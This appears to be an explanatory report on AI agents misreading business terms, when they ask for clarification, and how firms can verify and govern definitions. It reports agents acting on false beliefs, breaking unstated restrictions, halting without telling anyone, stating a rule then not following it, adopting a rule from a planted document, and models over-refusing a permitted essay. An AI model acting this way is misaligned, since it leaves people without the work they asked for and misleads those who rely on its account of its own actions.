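The rule uses the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If the agent never considers a second meaning of "inactive", that estimate is close to zero. An agent that assigns its reading a 99.99% probability calculates an expected loss of $3.60 on the campaign, so it doesn't ask, and the firm loses $36,000. The method Dong and colleagues tested has the same weakness, because a language model estimates the probabilities and a meaning that isn't among the candidates has no effect on the calculation.

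*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* found this pattern in two OpenAI models from early 2026. On database tasks, 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures came from applying a false belief. Giving them a way to ask a person barely changed how they failed, since they rarely detected that anything was missing.

A firm can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by giving it the probability that it has misread a term. If past checks showed that agents misread "inactive" one time in 50, the agent should use 2%, whatever its own confidence. The expected loss on the campaign is then $720, so the agent should ask.

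### How much do answers help?

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed the 900 database tasks in *BIRD-INTERACT* so that agents would need to ask a simulated user for missing information, although a lucky guess can sometimes succeed. For some tasks, they deleted a definition from the documentation. For example, one question about "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, but the entry for AVS is missing. Agents could ask only a limited number of questions.

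GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the 600 tasks in the main set when it had to follow a fixed conversation, and 17.00% when it could decide when to ask and when to search. Its score in the fixed conversation rose significantly when the researchers gave it the questions and answers from two other models' conversations. GPT-5 could therefore have written more of the queries if it had obtained the information it needed.

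A newer model gained far more from asking. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 of these tasks, all of which it could solve when given every clarification in advance. It answered 22.8% correctly without asking and 74.3% when it could ask. But on average it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in a task. In more than half of its correct answers, it had guessed right on at least one ambiguity it left unresolved.

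Guessing works less well in HiL-Bench, which deliberately uses gaps that an agent can neither look up nor easily guess. The table compares Claude Opus 4.8's results with those of four earlier models on HiL-Bench's 150 database tasks. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Test | Gaps it asked about | Solved when it could ask | Solved with everything supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
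| Claude Opus 4.8 | Li and colleagues | 73.9% | 74.3% | 100% (by selection) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | HiL-Bench | 61.2% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HiL-Bench | 59.2% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | HiL-Bench | 22.7% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | HiL-Bench | 14.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% |

All four models tested on HiL-Bench could solve most of the tasks once they had the missing information, and the models that asked about more of the gaps solved more tasks. A smaller model trained with rewards for relevant questions asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its programming, and vice versa, so it learned more than which terms are ambiguous.

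### Which gaps do agents notice?

Agents tend to ask when something stops them from working. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the restrictions in 48 computer tasks. They did 20,160 runs, using five models in four kinds of agent software. Agents asked a question in only about one run in ten with three of the kinds of software, and in about one in four with the other.

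When the restrictions were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke a restriction every time they finished. The researchers didn't answer any questions, so they estimated the benefit of an answer from the same agent's results with full instructions. On that estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the restrictions were missing, largely because agents seldom asked about them. Finance's rule on discounts resembles a missing restriction, since the campaign runs smoothly without it.

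Models also seem to have trouble spotting ambiguity about how to calculate a figure, such as whether revenue counts partner sales gross or net. *ARCS* (2026), which collected ambiguous questions about real databases, found that all three models it tested were poor at identifying this kind of ambiguity.

Even a recent model has trouble telling which missing facts matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld some of the facts. Some of the withheld facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan on 58% of the tasks.

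### Too many questions

Telling an agent to ask more often can make it ask about everything. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents either complete descriptions of software faults or shortened ones with key details missing. When the prompt said that asking was critical, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 82% of the shortened descriptions, up from 56% with a neutral prompt, and about 3% of the complete ones. But Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93% of the complete descriptions, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These models are old, but in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found that prompts alone led models to ask about every request or to ask vague questions.

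Li, Gong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 88.9% when they told it to ask ten questions per task instead of two. At $20 each, the eight extra questions would cost $160, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about $670. Many of the questions were wasted, though. At the higher setting, an average of 4.8 questions per task concerned a real ambiguity, 2.9 concerned details that didn't matter, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

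The agent also dropped good questions. When Li and colleagues asked it to plan its questions in advance, it planned 4.1 per task but asked only 3.3, because it became confident after the first few answers. They then stored the plan outside the model and blocked the final answer until the agent had asked or deliberately deleted every question. With this system, the agent asked 4.2 questions per task and got 81.3% of the tasks right. On a second, larger set of tasks, the system uncovered more ambiguities, but accuracy was 67.1% with or without it.

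An agent can save people's time by looking for the answer before it asks. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, but Sonnet obtained nearly as much information because it explored the code and asked only about what it couldn't find there. For a business term, this means checking the glossary before interrupting the manager.

People also pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. If the marketing manager approves the discount without reading the list, the question has cost $20 without preventing an error.

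### When the answer doesn't settle the matter

The marketing manager may not know that finance's definition governs discounts. If the agent asks what "inactive" means, the manager might say "people who aren't using the product". The agent would then make the same mistake and be more confident that it was right.

The agent does better here to ask about a case that the possible definitions treat differently, such as "Should customers who are still paying get this offer?" The manager can answer from the purpose of the campaign, without knowing any definition. For revenue in the published accounts, the agent has to ask someone in finance, because the manager's purpose doesn't decide how the firm must count partner sales.

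Suppose only half of all answers make the term's meaning clear. The value of asking about the campaign then falls from $10,800 to $5,400, which is still far more than the $20 the question costs. But an expected loss of $5,400 remains after the reply, so having asked doesn't make it safe to go ahead.

Most of these experiments used simulated users who had the right information and supplied it when an agent asked the right question. Real people are less forthcoming. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user who knows the missing facts, over 79 sessions. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies. The agents still corrected most of their plans within two revisions, but a later correction can't undo a discount that customers have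 already used.

### When no one replies

OpenAI's in-house data agent asks for clarification when a request is unclear. If nobody responds, it applies what Xu and colleagues call "sensible defaults". If a question about business growth gives no dates, for example, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions with each answer and links to the query results.

An agent can reasonably state its assumptions and proceed without asking when people will read its analysis before they act. Readers can easily see that a chart covers 30 days and ask for 90, but a stated definition is harder to check. A reader who sees "inactive" defined as "no login in 30 days" will object only if they know that the word has another meaning and that the difference matters.

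If nobody answers the agent's question, its guess is no more likely to be right, so falling back on a default is riskier when the agent is about to act. The agent should compare the expected loss from guessing with the cost of waiting. If each day's delay costs the firm $500 in lost renewals, waiting a day for a reply is much cheaper than risking $10,800 on a guess.

### Actions that are hard to undo

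If an agent isn't sure what a term means and the firm couldn't easily reverse the action, the agent can ask, show the results under each meaning, or decline to act.

| Behaviour | What the manager receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A question about who should get the offer | The agent must suspect a second meaning, and the manager must know the answer |
| Showing results under each meaning | A list of recipients and the cost of the discount for each meaning | The lists take longer to read and may leave out the right meaning |
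| Declining to act | A message that the agent has sent nothing, with the reason | Customers who have stopped paying get no offer until somebody responds |

*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates different readings of a user's database question, runs a query for each to confirm that the results differ, and then asks the user a question based on the differences. This avoids questions about ambiguities that don't affect the result. If the term determined who gets a discount, the system would have to compare the lists of accounts, not just their totals, because two definitions can select different customers but give the same total.

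Showing the results can help even when the agent has thought of only one meaning. If the preview lists 360 recipients, all marked as currently paying, the manager can see that these aren't the customers the campaign is meant to win back.

Declining is the safest choice if the agent also explains what it needs. She and colleagues recommend that an agent with an underspecified request ask for clarification or delay acting when necessary. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, however, agents sometimes stopped after writing a plan or completing a trial run, without asking anything. One combination of model and software did this in about a quarter of its runs, leaving the task undone and nobody aware that the agent needed an answer.

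Those experiments also suggest that agents don't become more careful as the stakes rise. Ji and colleagues gave agents 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old files, and varied how clear the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents, which ran fairly small models, acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems and couldn't be undone. They asked more often when the instructions didn't identify what to act on, but they didn't consistently ask more often when a mistake would do more damage.

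Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that the software around the model require confirmation for irreversible or wide-ranging actions. The invented firm could block any price change that affects more than 20 accounts until a person approves the list. This would work even if the agent saw only one meaning of "inactive", because the block depends only on the size of the change. The wording of the approval request would still matter, since a busy manager is more likely to question "360 customers, all currently paying" than "360 inactive customers".

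## How can anyone check that an agent took the intended meaning?

A person who approves an agent's work will catch a misreading only if they can recognise it. The marketing manager might notice 360 paying customers on a list of lapsed ones, but most misreadings are harder to spot. A firm may also want to test an agent before giving it real work. Some checks reveal much more than others.

### Asking the agent to explain the term

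The easiest check is to ask the agent what "inactive customer" means. This works fairly well on people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*). Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write incorrect haikus, so a person's correct definition is good evidence of understanding.

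Language models often define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. They also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a correct definition is still weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person.

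Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found a similar gap with rules that companies use. A model explained each of 587 policies that control who can access data on Amazon's cloud, rebuilt the policy from the explanation alone, and explained the rebuilt version. For models trained to reason step by step, the two explanations were on average 91% to 96% similar by an automatic measure. Yet the same models correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request only 59% to 68% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%.

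An agent could therefore recite finance's definition and still select accounts by last login. Asking it to classify a few accounts would reveal more.

### Competency questions

Ontology engineers write competency questions, which a finished ontology should be able to answer, in ordinary language. According to *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025), engineers use them to decide what an ontology should cover and later to test it, but often struggle to write clear and relevant ones. The invented software firm might ask, "Which customers were active in March?" or "Which free trials became subscriptions?"

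Such questions are good at finding gaps, since no query can answer a question about free trials if the ontology has no concept of one. They are poor at finding misreadings because a question passes whatever answer it gets. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Ontology Generation* (2025) counts a question as covered if some query can extract its answer, regardless of modelling quality. An ontology would therefore pass whether it used finance's definition and returned 1,000 active customers or used the product team's and returned 700.

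*CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark for ontologies that language models generate from competency questions, addresses a related problem in earlier test sets. They rarely specified which concepts or rules a question required, so it was unclear whether an ontology satisfied the question. A firm can make its own questions stricter by writing the expected answer beside each one. For example, "Is a free trial active if somebody used it yesterday?" tests for finance's meaning if the expected answer is recorded as "no".

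### Reconciling with known totals

Accountants check a figure by comparing it with a total from another source. If an agent calculates the invented firm's quarterly revenue as $70,000 and the accounts show $25,000, somebody will investigate the $45,000 difference and find that the agent counted the partner's sales gross.

Checking an agent's figures against a total only works with the right total. Groupon's net loss for 2010 was the same whether it reported revenue gross or net, so checking against the net loss would not have exposed the gross figure. The revenue Groupon first reported would have been a worse check, because an agent that repeated the company's error would have matched it exactly. A matching total also doesn't show whether the agent divided the revenue correctly between products.

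Many terms have no total to compare with. Auditors examine a company's revenue, but probably nobody outside the invented firm has counted its inactive customers. Audited figures also arrive months after the period they cover, too late to stop a discount.

### Reference queries

A company can instead write the correct answers itself. Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this for its in-house data agent. Staff choose questions about metrics that matter to them and write a "golden" SQL query by hand for each one. The test system sends each question to the agent, runs the SQL that the agent writes, and compares both the SQL and the results with the golden version.

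Two correct queries can look different, and a result may include a harmless extra column. An automatic grader therefore uses both the query comparison and the result comparison to give a score with an explanation. The tests run continuously while OpenAI develops the agent, so that staff notice if a change makes it worse. They also give early warning of problems in production.

Comparing the agent's result with a reference result tests what the agent does, which asking it for an explanation does not. At the invented firm, an agent that counted active customers by login would fail the test because it would return 700 where finance's query returned 1,000.

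The test covers only the metrics and wordings that somebody chose. An agent might pass the test for "How many active customers do we have?" and still misread a request to "win back inactive customers". The golden query can also be wrong, or it can return the same result as the agent's query by coincidence on the firm's current data.

### Looking for distinguishing cases

A distinguishing case is one on which the candidate definitions give different answers, so an agent using the wrong definition can't give the intended answer by coincidence. The simplest way to find one is to draw accounts at random and have someone in finance classify them.

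Suppose the invented firm also has 40,940 lapsed accounts and unused trials, which neither team counts as active. Finance and the product team then disagree about 420 of 42,000 accounts, or 1%. If two definitions differ on a share *p* of the records, the chance that a random sample of *n* records includes at least one difference is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of records that differ | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
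|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Finance would have to classify about 300 accounts by hand to be fairly sure of noticing a 1% difference, and about 3,000 for a 0.1% difference.

Sampling the accounts the agent is about to change takes much less work. All 360 accounts on the discount list belong to paying customers, so checking any one of them exposes the error. The reviewer should also look at a few accounts the agent left out, because checking only the list won't reveal that lapsed customers are missing.

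A constructed test case can be just as quick. For example, a test account that pays but hasn't logged in for two months shows whether an agent uses payments or logins, provided that somebody thought of logins as a possible meaning. Random sampling doesn't require that foresight, but it can't include situations that haven't happened yet, such as customers on a pricing plan that the firm will launch next year.

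The number of test cases needed grows much more slowly than the number of possible meanings. Four test accounts, one for each combination of paying or not and logging in or not, are enough to tell which of the 16 possible sets of combinations an agent counts as "active". With refunds as a third property, eight accounts can distinguish all 256 sets. This assumes that the agent classifies accounts consistently and that nothing else affects its choice.

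When both meanings are written as queries, a program can search for a case where their results differ. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) does this to check the marking of SQL benchmarks. It describes a small imaginary database with unknown values, then uses a solver to look for values that make the two queries return different results. For example, if one query selects every ID above 1 and the other selects every ID above 2, the solver finds a table containing ID 2, which only the first query selects.

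Klopfenstein and colleagues applied the search to ten systems on BIRD, a widely used SQL benchmark. The systems' measured accuracy was 11.3% to 14.2% lower than under the official test, which runs the system's query and a reference query on one fixed database. One question asked how many male patients with Behçet's disease met certain conditions, and both queries returned 2 on the fixed database. But the reference query counted examinations and the system's query counted patients, so their answers would differ if one patient had two examinations. The researchers thought either reading could be right, depending on whether the user wanted to know the hospital's workload or the number of people.

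They also found that when the two queries differed, the error was often in the reference query. In one case, all ten systems disagreed with a reference query because its author had written the condition incorrectly. A firm that treats every mismatch as the agent's mistake could train the agent to repeat the finance team's errors.

This kind of search suits agents well. If finance has an authorised query, the search can compare it with the agent's own query, so nobody has to think of a rival meaning in advance. But the search covers only databases up to a set size, and it may produce a combination of records that would never occur at the firm. Somebody then has to decide whether the difference between the queries matters.

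### When readers disagree

A firm can also find unclear wording by having several people or models apply the same definition independently. Where their answers differ, the wording may allow more than one meaning.

He and colleagues, whose work on ambiguous rules was discussed earlier, tested this by having five models judge whether chatbot responses complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", that happened in over 85% of conversations.

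To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy. If *p*ᵧ is the share of readers who give answer *y*, the disagreement is:

D = −Σ *p*ᵧ log *p*ᵧ

This is zero when everyone agrees. With two possible answers and logarithms to base 2, it reaches its maximum of 1 when readers split evenly. Among five readers, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

They then used a model to reword five disputed rules. This time the readers were a single model following 12 different methods of legal interpretation. Disagreement fell almost to zero. Rewording "minimize overall threats to humanity" as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced it from 0.413 to 0.033.

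Some rewordings clarified the rule but also changed it. One version of a rule requires a response to oppose torture, while another only forbids the response from promoting it. A soup recipe satisfies the second version but arguably not the first. He et al. asked seven people to look for such changes in meaning. The invented firm would need a similar check, because it could end all disagreement about "active" by adopting a definition that finance would reject, such as "logged in within 30 days".

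Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement on a much larger scale. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores and found substantial disagreement on more than 70,000 requests.

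The researchers then had three models check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour. By majority vote, the three models judged all five answers non-compliant or doubtful for 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement. If five quite different answers all fail, the specification may not allow an acceptable one. Some of these failures involved principles that contradict each other.

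The three judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model explained how a bank might assess loan applications. One judge accepted the explanation as educational, while another objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. A clearer rule on when to include a disclaimer would settle that disagreement. Because the judges often disagreed, the 9.7% figure is only approximate.

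The invented firm could use the same method by having several models and several finance employees classify a few hundred accounts according to its glossary. Any accounts they classified differently would give the firm distinguishing cases without anyone having to make them up.

#### Agreement on the wrong reading

If the models all agreed, the firm would learn less than if they disagreed, because models train on much of the same text and can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. The more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate models doesn't make the errors independent.

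*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in which every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation of the specification, which allows requests for opinions from anywhere on the spectrum. Searching for disagreement between the models would have missed it. Five models that all learned the public meaning of "active user" could likewise agree on 700 active customers. Finance employees don't share that training, so they make better second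 readers, although they may share habits of their own.

#### Testing a definition in its surroundings

A model may judge the same conversation differently when it sees a rule alone than when it sees that rule in a long document. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models with 500 conversations and 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's specification. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

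Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the models were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set. The verdict on the whole set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57.

Part of that increase may come from the number of rules, since one false alarm among the separate verdicts is enough to create a contradiction. If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 44% of conversations would have at least one across 57 rules. The experiment also doesn't establish which verdicts were right. Even so, the firm should test its definition of "inactive" inside the full glossary and prompt that the agent will use. Requiring a verdict on every rule wouldn't reliably solve the problem, since it made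 three of the six models more consistent and two less consistent.

### Translating policy into formal logic

Software can check every action an agent takes if the firm's policy is in a formal language. Suppose the policy is that win-back discounts go only to inactive customers, in finance's sense. A language model could translate it as:

win_back_discount(account) → not paid_in_last_30_days(account)

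The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true. A program that applied this rule before each discount would reject all 360, however the marketing agent interpreted "inactive".

Companies already use such checks. *VERAFI* (2025), which applies the method to finance, describes how language models turn written policies into rules that a solver can process, and names Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks as a practical example. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that converts an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into Cedar, a language for writing access rules. A separate program enforces those rules while the agent works.

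Before that, ordinary software checks the Cedar rules for faulty syntax, mismatches with the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. But a language model, not the software, checks whether the rules preserve the original meaning. If the translating model had turned "inactive" into "no login in 30 days", the rules would pass every software check and approve all 360 discounts.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) likewise argues that, in general, the guarantee from formal checking is only as good as the translation. It tests translations against a chosen reference version, without assuming that the reference captures everything the original writer meant.

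*interwhen* (2026) defines a translation as sound if the program's verdict matches the written rule for every possible input, and complete if the program covers every rule. The firm's translation would be unsound if it counted a refunded customer as paying when the policy didn't, and incomplete if it omitted a ban on offering the discount twice. *interwhen* also notes that loose instructions such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" are difficult to check.

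Vatsa and colleagues had models rebuild policies from the models' own explanations of them. The rebuilt policy was exactly equivalent to the original in 36% to 94% of cases for the reasoning models, and in 15% to 46% for the others. The researchers warn of small deviations, such as a rule that grants access to everything whose name begins with "project-" when the administrator meant only the "project-data" folder.

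Vatsa and colleagues conclude that using a language model to translate a specification is paradoxical. If the specification is complete and unambiguous, existing tools can translate it without a language model. If it is ambiguous, there is no correct answer to check the translation against. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic. Finance may not be able to write a perfect rule, but it can still say whether a particular customer should get the discount, and a handful of such decisions is enough to reject many bad translations.

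Their own software supports this more hopeful view. It calculates exactly which requests a policy allows, then uses a language model to make the result easier to read. If the simplified version differs too much from the exact one, the software shows the exact one. In a user study, it raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. People apparently find it much easier to check what a rule permits than the rule's code.

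### A proposal to block unauthorised definitions

In *Agentic AI Governance in the Reasoning Layer* (Doyle-Spare, 2026), Maureen Doyle-Spare, an independent practitioner in banking controls, proposes checking the agent's definition immediately before the agent acts. She was responding to a consultation by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. Her response is on the website of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, but the proposal is her own.

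Her main example is an agent that handles corporate loans and has to decide whether one is "approved". In the credit risk system, the word means that the loan is within the bank's risk appetite. In the covenant system, which tracks the conditions attached to loans, it means that the borrower has no outstanding breaches. In the collateral system, it means that the loan is adequately secured. The agent combines these into a working definition that no credit committee authorised, perhaps one that gives most weight to the collateral. It then applies that definition, and each system records a compliant result.

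A similar problem could arise in sanctions screening, where the agent's interpretation of "cleared" matters as much as the sanctions list. Doyle-Spare argues that existing controls examine what a system did and so miss an earlier change of meaning. A bank could follow BCBS 239, the Basel Committee's principles for accurate and complete risk data, and still have an agent that misinterprets the data.

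She proposes a score called the Semantic Deviation Index:

SDI = D(Sₐ, Sₒ)

Sₐ is the definition the agent is about to use, Sₒ is the authorised one, and D measures the difference between them on a scale from 0 to 1. If D exceeds the bank's limit for that term, a gate stops the agent until somebody confirms the definition. The bank also records both definitions and D, so that an examiner can later see what the agent took "approved" to mean.

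#### How to calculate the difference

Doyle-Spare leaves the choice of D to whoever implements it. Her suggestions include comparing the definitions through an ontology and measuring the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts are close together.

Embeddings are a risky way to compare explanations. When Vatsa and colleagues used them, the scores were high even though the models understood individual requests poorly. "An account that pays" and "an account that pays or logs in" are similar phrases, but at the invented firm the second includes 60 free trials that the first excludes.

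A firm can also count the cases on which the definitions disagree, but the result depends heavily on which cases it includes. Finance and the product team disagree about 420 accounts, which is 40% of the 1,060 that at least one of them calls active but only 1% of all 42,000. On the discount list, the agent's meaning is wrong for all 360 accounts. A bank with a 5% limit would allow the discount if it counted all 42,000 accounts, but stop it under either of the other two calculations. The accounts the agent is about to change seem the most relevant for a gate that controls actions.

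#### Whether the agent uses the definition it states

The gate also has to identify the definition the agent is using. The definition the agent states may not match what it does. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined this with poker, where a program can check each step. Agents estimated their chance of winning, restated a rule for using that estimate, announced a decision and then acted.

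The agents almost always carried out the decision they had announced, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, both now old models. But the decision often didn't follow from the rule. In one hand, Haiku stated a rule that required it to raise, then decided only to match the bet because its cards looked weak. Misapplications like this made up 13.9% of its decisions in one run, and an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them to 6.8%. They were much less common among DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

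A marketing agent could likewise state finance's definition, pass the gate and then write a query that uses the last-login column. Wang studied card games, so the rate for business definitions could be quite different. Still, the gate would be safer if it checked the query or the list of accounts instead of the agent's description of them.

#### What evidence exists

Doyle-Spare acknowledges that nobody has validated the index in a working system. Her loan and sanctions cases are illustrations, and she doesn't report how often agents combine definitions in this way. She also leaves open how to extract authorised definitions from a bank's systems and where to set the limits. She suggests starting with one term in one workflow and calls for experiments that introduce conflicting definitions among several agents and measure how far the errors spread.

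The problem she describes is plausible, since the agents in Eon's tests adopted a false counting rule from a planted document without confirming who wrote it. Her remedy may be more complicated than many cases require. If finance has an executable rule for "inactive", a program can run it on the 360 accounts and block the discount without calculating a score. An index would be more useful for terms such as "approved", whose authorised definition involves judgement and can't be written as a query, but the difference is also hardest to measure for those terms.

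## Who decides what a term means, and how do changes reach the agents?

Nobody can check an agent against the authorised definition until somebody has authorised one. At the invented software firm, finance and the product team count active customers differently, and both have good reasons. Finance needs to know who pays, because that determines the firm's income and who should get a discount. The product team needs to know who uses the software, because those people will notice when it breaks.

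If the firm imposed a single definition, all its reports would use the same count and an agent couldn't pick the wrong one. But if finance's definition applied everywhere, an email about an outage wouldn't reach the people using the 60 free trials. The product team would still need its own count and would probably keep it in a spreadsheet that nobody else could see.

The firm can instead keep both definitions, record what each is for and show how they relate. No formula converts one count into the other, so the firm has to compare individual accounts.

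| | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Active for finance | 1,000 |
| Minus accounts that pay without logging in | 360 |
| Plus free trials in use | 60 |
| Active for the product team | 700 |

Accountants call this a reconciliation. The firm has to redo it every month, because the 360 and the 60 will change. If more departments had their own definitions, the firm could reconcile each one to finance's instead of comparing every pair.

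Different names would help too, since "paying customer" and "customer in use" are harder to confuse than two kinds of "active customer". But a manager may still type "inactive", so the firm also needs a rule for which definition applies to which task.

A single definition makes most sense when people add up or compare figures from different departments. Chethan suggests a similar approach for factories, in which each site starts with its own record of which names refer to which equipment, and the company adds a shared layer when it needs to compare sites.

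### Ownership and approval

Each definition needs an owner, usually whoever is responsible for the decisions that depend on it. Finance would own the count used to set prices, and the product team would own the count used for outage emails. The firm should also record who approved each definition, for what purpose, and the date it takes effect.

The organisation also has to decide how widely each definition applies. Patel and colleagues distinguish four scopes for the knowledge that agents store: a single user, a team, the whole company and the world outside it. A user might have a preferred dataset, a team might share business definitions, and a regulator's guidance might apply to everyone. When an agent learns something new, someone has to decide who else should receive it and whether a conflicting version may remain in use.

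A definition can spread through a firm without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose that in March an agent has to count inactive customers, finds no definition and uses the date of last login. An analyst saves the query. In April another agent finds the saved query and copies it, and in May someone builds it into the weekly report. By June most of the firm's figures for inactive customers depend on logins, and a new employee would reasonably assume that this is the official definition.

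Tools that make work more consistent can also spread a misreading faster. Users of OpenAI's in-house data agent can package a recurring analysis, such as a weekly business report, as a reusable set of instructions. Xu and colleagues recommend this partly because it gives different users consistent results. If the original analysis relied on a misread term, everyone who reused it would get the same wrong result.

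A practice like this may eventually become the definition, though that's debatable. On Searle's account, institutional facts depend on collective acceptance, so if everyone at the firm relies on the login count, that may be what "inactive" now means there. Finance could settle this by approving or rejecting the practice. But a company can't change the meaning of a term that an outside body controls just by using it differently. For example, Shell's engineers had followed the company's guidelines for years, but the barrels still didn't qualify as "proved".

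The firm could require agents that improvise a definition to label it unapproved, send it to the owner and stop using it after 30 days if nobody has approved it. This rule would also cover the loan agent in Doyle-Spare's proposal, which combines three departments' meanings of "approved" into one that no committee authorised.

### Authorities outside the company

Sometimes an outside body writes the definition. When the IASB (2024) issued IFRS 18, its new standard on financial statements, it cited a study of 100 companies in which more than 60 reported an operating profit, calculated in at least nine ways. IFRS 18 gives operating profit a single definition, so a company's finance department no longer decides what the term means, only how to apply it.

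The SEC, by contrast, lets each company define its own business metrics. Its guidance in the Federal Register (2020) names "active customers" and monthly active users as examples of the metrics it covers, but doesn't define them. The SEC generally expects a company to publish its definition and method of calculation, and to explain why the metric is useful to investors and how managers use it.

A company that changes its method should consider disclosing, where material, what is different, why it made the change and how the change affects current and earlier figures. If the change is significant enough, the company should also consider recalculating the earlier figures. Groupon disclosed such a change in a 2011 footnote about "featured merchants" but did not recalculate the earlier figures.

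The guidance also limits how far a company's public and internal definitions can diverge, since the metrics it publishes shouldn't differ materially from those its managers use to run the business. The invented firm may have two counts of active customers, but if its managers based their strategic decisions on the 700, it would be hard to justify giving investors only the 1,000.

In BCBS 239, published in 2013, the Basel Committee expects a bank to assign ownership of its risk data and to keep a dictionary of concepts, so that different departments define data consistently. A bank may still use more than one data model if it has reliable automated procedures to reconcile them. This resembles the arrangement in which finance and the product team keep separate counts and reconcile them.

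The SEC's guidance and BCBS 239 predate today's AI agents and contain no rules specific to them. A February 2026 statement on IFRS 18 by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has no such rules either and addresses companies' managers, audit committees and auditors. A company therefore remains responsible for a figure that an agent calculates. The SEC also reminds companies to consider whether they have effective controls to keep important metrics consistent and accurate. Those controls would presumably cover an agent that calculates the metrics.

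### Four kinds of change

A definition that was right last year can lead to a wrong answer this year for several reasons, which need different responses.

| What changes | Example | What to update | What to do with earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
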